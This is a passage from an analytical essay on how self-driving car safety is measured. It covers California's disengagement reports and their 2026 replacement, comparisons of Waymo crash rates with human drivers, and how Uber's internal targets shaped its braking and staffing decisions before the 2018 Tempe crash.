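| Company | Automated miles, 2019 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
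| Baidu | 108,300 | 205 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 1,022 | 6,476 |
| Nuro | 68,762 | 1,028 | 2,022 |
| Zoox | 67,015 | 1,922 | 1,596 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 1.1 | 118 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 87 | 95 |

Baidu, the Chinese search company, ranked ahead of Waymo with four cars and six disengagements, after an 88-fold improvement in one year. With so few disengagements, Baidu's figure is imprecise. If disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for its true figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which includes the scores of both Waymo and Cruise. Apple's miles per disengagement rose about a hundredfold in a year when its cars drove less than a tenth as far as before. VentureBeat described Apple's year as a regress, which fits the fall in mileage but not the rise in miles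 per disengagement.

### Raising the ratio without better driving

The easiest way for a company to raise its miles per disengagement is to drive on easier roads. Suppose its software disengages once per 100 miles in the city and once per 10,000 miles on the highway. If the company drives 5,000 miles in each setting, it can expect 50 disengagements in the city and 0.5 on the highway, or 198 miles per disengagement. If it drives 500 miles in the city and 9,500 on the highway with the same software, it can expect 5 disengagements in the city and 0.95 on the highway, or 1,681 miles per disengagement.

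To raise the score from 198 to 1,681 on the original mix of roads, the engineers would have to increase the distance between city disengagements about ninefold, to 917 miles. Real improvement can also barely change the score. If the engineers double the distance between city disengagements from 100 to 200 miles, and the company then does 90% of its testing in the city to find harder problems, the score rises only from 198 to 222.

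A company's disengagement ratio can also improve if its safety drivers become slower to take over, as Campbell's law predicts they may. Slower takeovers can lead to more crashes. Fortune (2016) reported in April that human drivers had prevented Google's cars from causing an accident 13 times. If the drivers had not intervened those times, Google would have had a better ratio but more than twice the 11 crashes it recorded from 2009 to 2015.

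Companies also have discretion in how they classify disengagements. Aurora, which Chris Urmson started after leaving Google, internally sorted its disengagements into "reactionary" ones, where the driver feared that something unsafe was about to happen, and "policy" ones, where the driver took over ahead of a situation that the software had not yet learned to handle. A policy takeover before a roadworks site is good evidence of what the car cannot do, but someone could argue that the driver was following a schedule and that safety did not require the takeover.

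The effects of changes in testing procedure are hard to separate from those of changes in software. Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, reported 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of 2019 and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second half, so its miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 to 20,110. The company attributed this to both upgrades and revamped testing procedures. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is unclear from the totals how much of it came from improvements to the car.

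Finally, the reports covered only California. Waymo did most of its real-world driving elsewhere, especially in Phoenix, and Tesla reported only 12.2 automated miles in California for all of 2019. Baidu had driven more than 1.8 million miles in Chinese cities. The reporting rule allowed a company to test immature software in another state or country and bring it to California once it worked well, though nothing in Baidu's figures shows that it did so.

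### Miller's criticism, Urmson's statement and a defence of the reports

In April 2019, Robbie Miller, a former operations manager at Uber, published a study of the self-driving industry. He had warned Uber's executives about its test programme days before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower*, he compared California's reports with data on ordinary drivers from the Strategic Highway Research Program and concluded that the test cars had more injuries per mile than an average driver with a few years' experience.

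Miller also said companies inflated miles per disengagement by using "their own absurd definitions of what a disengagement is", which excluded thousands of safety-related events, while companies that reported honestly appeared far behind. He added that the metric gave safety drivers a reason not to take over in unsafe situations.

The point about safety drivers follows from the arithmetic, but the charge that companies erased thousands of events depends on inside knowledge, and Miller names no company in the remarks that The Truth About Cars quotes. He also had a commercial interest as chief safety officer of Pronto, a company led by Anthony Levandowski that was developing driver assistance for trucks. He praised Pronto in the study.

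His comparison of injuries per mile partly measures how other people drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of federal crash reports on automated driving systems, summarises earlier work on California's first reports, from September 2014 to March 2017. In most of those crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, usually when the self-driving car was stopped or nearly stopped. The injury rate is still relevant, because a car that stops unexpectedly may make such crashes more likely, but it is weak evidence that the software drives worse than a person.

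In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Urmson (2020) raised another objection to the league table. He called it misguided to treat the data as a "report card", as people historically had, because rates on an empty highway are not comparable to rates in a dense city. Aurora's own rate had hardly moved, from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 automated miles, which Urmson said was by design. In a typical mile in 2019, Aurora's cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as the year before.

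This explanation is plausible, but a company whose software had stalled could give the same one, and a reader of the report could not tell the two cases apart. Urmson preferred to emphasise Aurora's virtual tests, which had grown more than a hundredfold to over 735,000 a day. That number also measures activity, and a company can raise it by buying more computers.

Waymo and Cruise complained about the ranking, as low-scoring companies did, even though both were near the top. Kyle Vogt of Cruise compared suburban driving to a beginner ski slope and chaotic urban driving to an expert one. Embark, which developed self-driving trucks, stopped releasing its voluntary disengagement figures and said it had moved to metrics based on the scenarios its trucks encountered. In the same announcement, it reported 449,837 automated miles without a crash.

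Embark's choice also shows why California's reports were useful. No federal rules required comparable figures, and companies free to choose their own metrics tend to publish flattering ones. California at least required every tester to report its miles and disengagements each year, even when the numbers were embarrassing. Very large differences between companies were probably meaningful too. Lyft had 1,667 disengagements in 42,930 miles, or one every 26 miles, roughly 500 times Waymo's rate. Different roads and counting methods could explain part of that gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

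The ratio is most useful for tracking one company over time. If a team drives the same routes, gives its safety drivers the same instructions and keeps its definitions fixed, a lasting rise in miles per disengagement probably reflects better software. But the rule did not require fixed routes or instructions, and the league table gave companies no reason to adopt them. Individual disengagements can also help engineers find faults. Aurora traced a quarter of its 142 reportable disengagements in 2019 to a single software problem, which it fixed early in the year.

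### Why total mileage is also weak evidence

A company can avoid having to define a disengagement by announcing only how far its cars have driven. Waymo, for example, announced in early 2020 that it had passed 20 million miles on public roads. Such totals are usually far too small to show how safe the cars are, though they can sound like evidence of safety.

In Kalra and Paddock's formula, the distance a fleet must cover without a death at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the human death rate per mile, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives their figure of 275 million miles.

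The companies testing self-driving cars in California in 2019 drove a total of 2.88 million miles. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 73% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, using the version of the formula that allows for failures. Accepting a lower level of confidence reduces the requirement. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles if there were no deaths, but few people would want to license a driver at that level of confidence.

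Driving these distances can show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, but showing that it is better can take many more miles. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate H. Kalra and Paddock's test requires the estimated rate plus its margin of error to fall below H, so the expected gap of 0.2H must exceed 1.645 × √(0.8H/n), where n is the number of miles driven. Solving for n gives about 5 billion miles.

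The formula also assumes a constant death rate, which would suit a finished product but not software that is still changing. Cruise was releasing major updates as often as twice a week in 2019, according to VentureBeat, so it had driven most of its miles on versions it no longer used. If each update makes the car safer, the old miles understate its safety. But an update can also introduce a new fault, and the old miles provide no information about it.

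### California replaces the disengagement report

In April 2025, the California DMV opened a comment period on new rules for self-driving vehicles. Companies collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. In its revised proposal that December, the DMV supported replacing the reports, and the final rules, approved on 28 April 2026, abolished them.

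The DMV said it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance, because safety drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. Companies had a clear interest in this change because it spared them an annual ranking. Their interest does not make the argument wrong, and Miller, a critic of the companies, had condemned the same metric seven years earlier.

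The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the annual figure with several monthly ones. Companies testing with safety drivers report each system failure that leads the driver to take over. Companies testing driverless cars report immobilizations, including how long the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on rail tracks. Both groups report automated miles and hard braking. These requirements begin 120 days after the regulations take effect.

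The new definition of a system failure still leaves room for judgement. It covers malfunctions that prevent the system from reliably performing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". A broken sensor clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a failure has occurred when everything works as designed but the car misjudges a cyclist's path and the safety driver takes over. The old rule would count that takeover if safety required it, but under the new one a company could say that nothing had malfunctioned.

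Companies commonly replay a takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done, and Waymo told VentureBeat that it ran its disengagements through its simulator. A company that trusts its simulator might leave out of its reports every takeover that it predicts would have ended harmlessly. California now closes this gap by requiring companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts.

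Hard braking involves much less judgement. A company must report an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can apply this test to every trip. But the test leaves out slower streets, and engineers could tune the software to brake just below the threshold, which would be dangerous unless the car also started braking earlier.

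California's DMV still makes total mileage a condition for permits. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it tests driverless cars, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it applies to deploy them. Even without a single crash, 50,000 miles would show with 95% confidence only that the cars crash less than once every 16,700 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

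### Driverless crash rates against human ones

Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can disengage the system, but researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo has supplied most of the data. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues published a first peer-reviewed comparison, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Their later paper, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles and separates eleven types of crash. Waymo lists 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

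Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. Against drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the advantage does not come mainly from comparing new Waymo vehicles with older cars.

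*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study published in July 2026, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger conducted it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged, and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 89 of the crashes that met this test involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them driverless.

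Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

Waymo's own analysis in June 2026, which covers more miles and more severe outcomes, reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over more than 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). It also reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with injuries of any kind. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the differences as 45 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 306 with airbag deployments and 707 with any injury. A 94% reduction that amounts to 45 crashes implies about 48 for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo.

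The intervals below are 95% Poisson limits calculated from such counts. They account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not for any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 68% | 60–76% |
| Waymo | 220 million | Any reported injury | 82% | 79–85% |
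| Waymo | 220 million | Airbag deployment | 82% | 77–86% |
| Waymo | 220 million | Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 82–99% |

Chance alone cannot explain any of these differences. The benchmarks are a more serious concern, because people and companies report crashes differently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), federal rules require companies to report even a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers usually report only injuries or damage above a state threshold, often $1,000. Teoh and colleagues' reasonable-person test is meant to make the two comparable, but it depends on judgement and on the companies' own descriptions.

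Jang's study gives an idea of how much this might matter. A language model applied a similar test to the same kind of description and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% for the IIHS. If the same difference applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the number counted as reportable would rise from 64 to about 79, and the reduction would fall from 68% to about 61%. Jang also found 512 crashes in which the company's form named a police agency. In 237, the model classed the crash as too minor to report and the description never mentioned the police. People reading only the descriptions could make the same mistake.

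The result would disappear, though, only if Waymo had had about 203 reportable crashes, more than three times as many as the IIHS counted. Human drivers also underreport crashes, which makes their crash rate look lower and so understates Waymo's advantage. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* cites the IIHS's caution that police never hear of roughly half of all crashes and a third of injuries.

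Injury figures are harder to compare when some cars are empty, because a crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving automated cars caused an injury, against 66% for human drivers. The figure for occupied automated cars alone was 44%, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. This hardly matters for pedestrians, but an 82% reduction in injury crashes does not necessarily mean an 82% reduction in a passenger's risk.

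The results also vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Austin contributed only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or less would greatly change the result. San Francisco's smaller reduction is harder to dismiss, although Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may be responsible. The study excluded freeways because Waymo did not operate on them during the period.

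Jang compared the mix of crashes, which does not require mileage data. If an automated car is especially good, compared with people, at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of theirs. The share of crashes that involved turning across oncoming traffic was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions, and the share that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit it (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. These figures cannot show whether the cars crash less often overall, but they are consistent with the reductions that the mileage-based studies found for the same kinds of crash.

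Streetsblog USA also objects that the human average is too low a standard. The average includes people who drive drunk, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, and assuming that drunk drivers cover a negligible share of the miles, the human death rate falls to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need about 470 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matched that rate. But a stricter standard could delay deployment, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars allowed on the road earlier might improve faster and save more lives overall, though a bad crash could also provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

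Most companies have not published the figures needed for such a judgement. The IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company because it had mileage data only for Waymo.

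## Uber's test targets and the Tempe crash, 2016–2018

Uber did much of its testing in Arizona, which did not require companies to publish how well their cars drove, so most of its figures became public through leaks. They show which measures the managers of Uber's self-driving unit tracked in the year before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

### What Uber counted

In the autumn of 2016, a few weeks after Uber began carrying passengers in Pittsburgh, Anthony Levandowski set its engineers the goal of having cars running in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Anand describes the internal document that records this goal in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Engineers worried that the goal was too aggressive. In December Uber instead launched a trial in San Francisco with two people in each car, and on the first day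 one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed human error, but the New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself.

Uber's truck company, Otto, reached a milestone of sorts in October 2016, when its truck carried beer 120 miles along a Colorado highway while the driver sat in the sleeper berth and state troopers drove alongside. Otto had spent a month practising on the route for 16 hours a day, and had finished five test runs in a row, 625 miles in all, without a human taking over. By the formula applied earlier to Google's ten routes, those runs show with 95% confidence only that the truck averaged more than about 209 miles between takeovers on that road. Steven Shladover, an automation researcher, told Anand that such a demonstration "doesn't prove anything about the readiness of the technology" for public use.

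Uber tracked its cars' total miles driven and three ratios. Miles per intervention, its name for miles per disengagement, counted takeovers of every kind and could include the car handing back control near the end of a trip. Miles per critical intervention counted only cases where the system gave up control or the human took it to prevent a likely collision. The third ratio was miles per "bad experience", such as the car braking too hard, jerking forcefully or doing something else that might startle a passenger.

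In one week of March 2017, 43 Uber cars drove 20,354 miles and averaged 0.8 miles per intervention, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Intervention Every Mile*. That is about 25,000 interventions, or nearly 600 per car. On Scottsdale Road, a straight 24-mile stretch, the cars averaged 0.67 miles per intervention and 2 miles per bad experience. On a loop at Arizona State University, they averaged 1.3 miles per intervention and 7 miles per bad experience, and drove 449 miles without a critical intervention. Uber described that week's passenger experience as "not great" in its report, although the week before was worse and included an event that might have injured someone.

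A year later, Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, as Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, using 100 pages of company documents. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per disengagement in California. Comparing these figures overstates the real gap between the companies, because Waymo left out thousands of routine takeovers a year that it considered unrelated to safety, while Uber's count could include even a planned handover.

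### The chief executive's ride

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, considered closing the self-driving unit before deciding it mattered to the company's future. The Arizona team saw his planned visit to Phoenix as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention, according to the New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Employees called it "Dara's ride" or "Dara's run". The ride was originally due around April 2018, according to Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, but Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* describes a year-end demonstration.

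The 13-mile target was too low for that purpose. Uber's test loop in Tempe was 11.2 miles long. If interventions occur at random, a car that averages 13 miles between them has only a 42% chance of completing the loop without one.

Before it began preparing for the ride, Uber had changed how it staffed its cars. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one operator at the wheel and another who watched the car's planned path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, who now made notes on a tablet. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had safety concerns about this. One software engineer compared the new arrangement to watching a phone for 10 to 15% of the time.

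Uber said that the tablet made the second job easier and that using one operator let it run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with a pair of drivers. One operator emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit. A former engineer said the operators felt they "were being asked to drive around in circles" while their feedback changed nothing.

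The 4brad blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* attributes the change to a rush for miles before the demonstration, but calls this odd because test cars are usually scarcer than people to sit in them. The Tempe figures support that doubt. By March 2018, Uber had 40 cars there and 254 operators, who were divided into ten teams on overlapping shifts. If the teams were equal in size, about 76 operators were on shift at the time of the crash, almost enough for two in every car.

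According to Julie Bort's investigation for Business Insider, a November 2017 document set the team a limit of one bad experience per ride. Two days later, according to another message, engineers were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. The timing suggests that the engineers may have done this to meet the target, and Matousek and Bort, citing employees and documents, report that the decision was partly motivated by a wish to impress Khosrowshahi.

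One bad experience per ride was a demanding standard for these cars. At the rate Uber measured on the university loop in March 2017, an 11.2-mile ride would have had about a 52% chance of staying within that limit. For a 95% chance, the car would have needed to average about 32 miles per bad experience. Uber could have reached that average by improving the software or by making it brake less often. The comfort of ordinary customers is an unlikely reason for the goal, since Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same month.

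Pressure to add miles was strong by December. Ryan Kelley, an operator in Pittsburgh, said managers wanted as many miles as possible and discouraged toilet breaks because restarting a car could take up to an hour. Uber says it allowed short paid breaks as needed. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, which reported Kelley's account, also cites half a dozen employees and internal documents as evidence that Meyhofer wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive metrics such as miles driven. Uber fired Kelley in January for allegedly letting a car roll through a stop sign, which gave him a reason to be bitter, but the evidence about Meyhofer does not depend on him.

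Kelley's account also supports Uber's concerns about braking. For three hours one day, his car braked hard and needlessly whenever it passed someone on the pavement, which gave him a pounding headache and blurred vision. The manager responsible for safety tried the car himself and suspended testing on the route. This happened after the November message, so either that release did not include the change or the change still allowed fairly hard stops.

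### Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, then a manager in Uber's test operations, emailed Meyhofer, the software chief Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. He warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had performed badly. The Information, which obtained the email, says he also warned that Uber had not trained its operators properly and had kept those who repeatedly made mistakes.

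The records Uber later gave to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, only partly support Miller. They list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal one. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. In two the Uber car hit something, and in the other two a pedestrian vandalised it. Miller could still have been right about the cause if many of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking, or if he was also counting crashes in manual mode.

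His complaint about discipline has better support. Uber's rules called for dismissing operators who used a phone at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

### The crash in Tempe

Five days after Miller's email, at 9:58 on a Sunday night, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at a point with no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV with one operator aboard, was on its second lap of the 11.2-mile loop and was driving itself at about the 45 mph speed limit.

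The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
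| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
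| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. A short sequence of those positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without them, the software predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

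The system's designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking. According to the NTSB's final report, the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it failed to do in Tempe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described a broader fault, reporting that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk.

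Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, which is some 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole loop. Operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing between junctions, and Uber trained them for it. The driving had evidently given Uber the information it needed about jaywalkers, but the engineers had not yet put it into the software, and a count of miles would have gone up whether or not they did.

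When the software finally detected an emergency, a rule that Uber called action suppression took effect. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rule, which applied when avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. The software held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. After that second, it would brake up to those limits if this could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

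When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at once within its existing limits would have slowed it to about 30 to 35 mph by that point, instead of the actual 39. After the crash Uber removed the suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20. With both changes and the same maximum deceleration, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The low jerk limit therefore mattered more than the one-second pause, and both mattered less than the four seconds the software had already lost.

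Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies said that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

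### What the NTSB concluded

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the centre console. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She said she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data contradict this. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

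The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving software because she was visually distracted by her personal phone "throughout the trip". It attributed three contributing factors to the inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms to address their automation complacency. Two further factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

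Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The operator had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. This complicates the use of miles per intervention as a safety target. If the software improves from one intervention every mile to one every 13 miles, it fails less often, but the operator has more time to become inattentive between failures.

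Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled that role.

The NTSB did not mention the ride or the targets in its probable cause. Uber's desire for more miles is a more convincing explanation for dropping the second operator than the one NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg suggested in a separate statement, that the car was performing as expected or better. The fleet was struggling to drive 13 miles without help, and Uber itself said it wanted to run more cars.

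### Smoothness against safety

Bad experiences are a reasonable proxy for some faults. A car that brakes for leaves has poor perception, and it should brake for them less often as its perception improves. But an engineer can also reduce the count by programming the car to brake less, without improving its perception. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this would be a causal failure.

Suppose that over some distance the software brakes hard 100 times, 99 times needlessly and once for a person in the road. Each needless stop has a one in a thousand chance of causing a rear-end crash. If Uber switches off hard braking, it can expect about 0.1 fewer rear-end crashes, but the operator has to deal with the one real emergency. If operators miss 5% of such emergencies, the change adds 0.05 crashes, so crashes fall overall. If they miss a third, perhaps because they spend a third of the drive looking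 at a phone, it adds 0.33 crashes, and these are likely to be worse than a rear-end crash. In both cases the number of bad experiences falls by 100, so the smoothness score improves by the same amount.

Whether it was safe to suppress braking depended on how well the operators were watching, which none of the leaked ratios measured. Uber made the car rely more on its operators within weeks of cutting their number from two to one per car, and it rarely checked on the remaining operator.

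The targets also conflicted. With the car's hard braking turned off, an attentive operator had to take over in a real emergency, which lowered miles per intervention. The easiest way to score well on both measures was for neither the car nor the operator to brake. No evidence has emerged that Uber told operators to hold back, but holding back would have improved the scores.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and that it expected the operator to handle real emergencies. Kelley's headaches and the 25 rear-end crashes suggest that the concern had merit. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for removing other layers of protection at the same time. 4brad also considers it acceptable to leave emergencies to competent operators, and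 doubts that "disabled" is the right word if Uber never had emergency braking that worked well enough to use.

Two details weaken the idea that the smoothness goal explains the software's design. NTSB investigators found that the software did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking, although IEEE Spectrum had reported that it did. An alert would not have made the ride less smooth, so leaving it out looks like poor safety engineering. The classification faults did not help the smoothness score either, except by accident. Uber also seldom enforced its phone policy, which would have been just as dangerous if no chief executive had been coming to visit.

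Other evidence suggests that Uber misdirected its effort. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the software it had by September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber had fixed in about six months a problem that its operators had been encountering on the road, although the NTSB notes that it had planned some of the technical changes before the crash. One developer told Business Insider that he asked for data on what the car could not yet do, learned that nobody had collected any, and met resistance when he pressed for it. A team that measures passenger comfort every week but keeps no list of the hazards its car can't handle is likely to neglect those hazards.

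Goodhart's law therefore explains part of what happened. The reporting gives good reason to think that the ride and the push for more miles influenced the decisions about braking and staffing, which left the car more dependent on a single person. The reporting does not show that the car would have stopped for Herzberg if those decisions had been different.

### What Uber rewarded

No known bonus depended on these targets. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a bonus scheme that graded operators on professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. The operator in the crash had received an award under this scheme for the last quarter of 2017. Engineers who came from Otto had been promised stock for technical milestones, but published accounts of the deal do not mention miles per intervention or bad experiences.

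The known reward was the project's survival and the approval of Khosrowshahi, who would decide its future. About 1,000 people worked in the unit, so this could have been a stronger incentive than a modest bonus. It was also harder to design safely. A written bonus plan can say that nobody gets paid if the team weakened a safety system to reach the target. Khosrowshahi's opinion of a ride had no such condition, and a passenger cannot tell from a smooth trip whether the car would have braked for someone in the road.

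After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended that the unit revise operators' performance metrics to promote attentiveness and safety. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing emergency braking, but by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near the unit's Pittsburgh headquarters.

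## Launch dates and funding conditions, 2018–2026

Waymo had promised to start a paid robotaxi service in 2018, and it opened one in the suburbs of Phoenix on 5 December, less than nine months after the crash in Tempe. Each car still carried a safety driver, and only a few hundred people who had already been trying out the cars could book a ride. Many people had expected the first paying customers to get driverless cars, because Waymo had begun testing on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat a year earlier. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

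### What counts as a launch

Unlike a mile, a launch has no agreed definition. A company decides whether to charge fares, whether to keep a safety driver, who can ride, and where and when the cars will run. If the launch date is close and the cars are not ready, the company can relax whichever condition is hardest to meet.

| Launch | Did riders pay? | Was the car driverless? | Who could ride? |
|---|---|---|---|
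| Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, December 2018 | Yes | No | A few hundred existing testers |
| Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Cruise, San Francisco, February 2022 | No | Yes | People who signed up |
| Cruise, San Francisco, June 2022 | Yes | Yes | People who signed up, at night and in part of the city |
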